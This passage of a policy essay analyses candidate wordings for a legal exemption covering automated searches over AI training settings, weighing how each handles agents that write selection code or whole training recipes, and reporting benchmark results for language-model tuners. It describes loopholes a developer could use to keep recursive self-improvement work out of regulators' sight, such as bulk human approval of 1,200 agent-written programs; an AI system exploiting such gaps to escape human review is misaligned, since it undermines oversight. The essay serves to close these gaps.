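| Learning rate | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Domain weights | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Domains drawn by a model | Probably exempt | Uncertain | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Selection code from an agent | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Whole recipe for the successor | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |

### Numerical settings only

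> This exemption covers only the choice of numerical values for training settings.

This wording excludes programs and whole recipes. But it permits the third-year search, because the weights are numbers even though a model decided what they measure. It also lets a developer number 108,000 designs and call the number a setting. A drafter could block both by requiring that a person define each setting before the search begins.

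It unnecessarily burdens people who tune settings that aren't numbers. For example, a hospital statistician might compare three types of model, and one of the 14 settings that Ferreira and colleagues extracted was a choice among six attention patterns. Allowing short lists of options would solve this.

Companies might lose little performance under the limit. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, the best conventional tuner reached 0.9768 bits per byte (lower is better) by varying the 14 settings. The best agent that was free to edit the code, using Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.9770. These were five-minute runs on a model with about 50 million parameters, and newer agents may do better. If they do, companies will lose more performance under the limit, but the limit will also matter more.

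### No general-purpose models as proposers

> This exemption does not apply if a general-purpose AI model proposes the candidates.

This wording excludes the fourth- and fifth-year searches because of what runs them, regardless of the candidates' form. It may not exclude the third-year search, in which the model defines the categories but a sampler and a formula propose the weights. To exclude that search too, the drafter would have to extend the wording to cover models that define the choices.

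A company could also train a model that only writes training recipes, then argue that the model is not general-purpose. Gao and colleagues have already fine-tuned an open model for post-training work. A developer might even benefit from the specialization.

The burden of this limit would fall on engineers who use a language model for ordinary tuning. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) introduces LLMTuna, a tool in which a language model reads earlier results, and sometimes the training code, then proposes the next configuration. The tool requires each setting to be a decimal, a whole number or a choice from a list. A language model that can only return a learning rate is no more dangerous here than a random sampler, but the limit would still deny it the exemption.

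Mixed systems would cause disputes. Centaur, a method by Ferreira and colleagues, runs 70 percent of trials with a conventional algorithm and uses a language model for the rest, where the model nearly always overrides the algorithm. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 0.9739, the best result in their tests but only about 0.3 percent better than the best conventional tuner. Several methods that relied on language models alone did worse than random search on the same 14 settings. If the exemption excluded tuners that use language models, engineers would therefore lose some convenience but no large advantage.

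### No use for frontier models

> This exemption does not apply to a search whose results help to determine how anyone trains a frontier model.

Of the four limits, only this one fully protects the hospital statistician while denying Tarnbrook the exemption for all five searches. But it treats the learning-rate search like the whole recipe. If the underlying ban covers small trial models, Tarnbrook could not even test five learning rates. Its engineers would have to guess, which could waste a very expensive run without making anyone safer.

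The limit also depends on tracing results from one model to another. Tarnbrook could let an agent develop a recipe for a small product, then publish the recipe and adopt it a year later as common knowledge. It could also buy a recipe from a smaller company. NVIDIA has released the ClimbMix corpus with its optimized mixture built in, so a developer who trains on it uses the results of a search without running one.

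University researchers would have a different problem, because they can't know who will use their work. If such a rule had existed in 2024, the RegMix team could have broken it when a frontier developer adopted the method. The law should place the duty on the company that uses the results, because that company knows what it is training.

### Logs and human approval

> This exemption applies only if the developer records every candidate and a named person approves the final recipe before training begins.

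This wording forbids none of Tarnbrook's searches, but it would let a regulator see how the work had changed over five years. Complete logs would also make it easier to check the estimates that developers might have to give under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act.

Like that bill, it does not catch poor review. If the named person approved whatever scored best, the fifth-year search would remain exempt. The paperwork would burden small organizations most, although a drafter could apply the duty only to companies above a certain size.

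Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an article on regulating recursive self-improvement, sets out a Chinese proposal with five tiers of rules. Ordinary research assistance would need no extra restriction, and automatic optimization toward a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. A system that forms its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure would face limits on its resources and compulsory outside testing. A system that does most of the research would need a special license and continuous audits. The top tier, complete recursive self-improvement, could not proceed without supervision.

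The plan also requires human approval of every major change and prevents one system from controlling every step from proposal to evaluation. That separation would make Tarnbrook's fifth-year search harder to run unnoticed. But "fixed goal" is a poor test for the logging tier. AutoData's goal was fixed, since every program was judged by the same score, yet it could try almost any kind of program. A drafter who borrowed the tiers should instead ask whether the options were fixed.

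### A combined clause

The most useful parts of these limits fit together in two sentences:

> This exemption covers a search that selects only values within ranges, or options from a list, that a person approved before the search began. A developer of frontier models may rely on it only if the developer records every candidate and who approved the ranges and the list.

Tarnbrook's learning rates and domain weights would remain exempt. So would LLMTuna if someone set a range for each number, which the tool does not require. The third-year search would qualify only if a person had approved the model's 40 categories before the search for weights began. That seems reasonable, because a person can read 40 descriptions and open some documents in each category.

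The selection programs and the whole recipe would fall outside the exemption because an agent that learns from its results writes most of its candidates during the search, so nobody can approve them beforehand.

The clause requires a person to approve the list, not write it, because a company may have AI write most of its code, including the files that list its settings. Requiring a person to write the list would disqualify harmless searches at such a company. Tarnbrook could exploit this by having an agent write 1,200 selection programs in advance, getting one engineer to approve them all, and then running a conventional search over the list. A serious review would take 300 hours at 15 minutes per program. To prevent approval in bulk, the drafter could cap the number of options on a list at a few dozen, or exclude lists of programs altogether.
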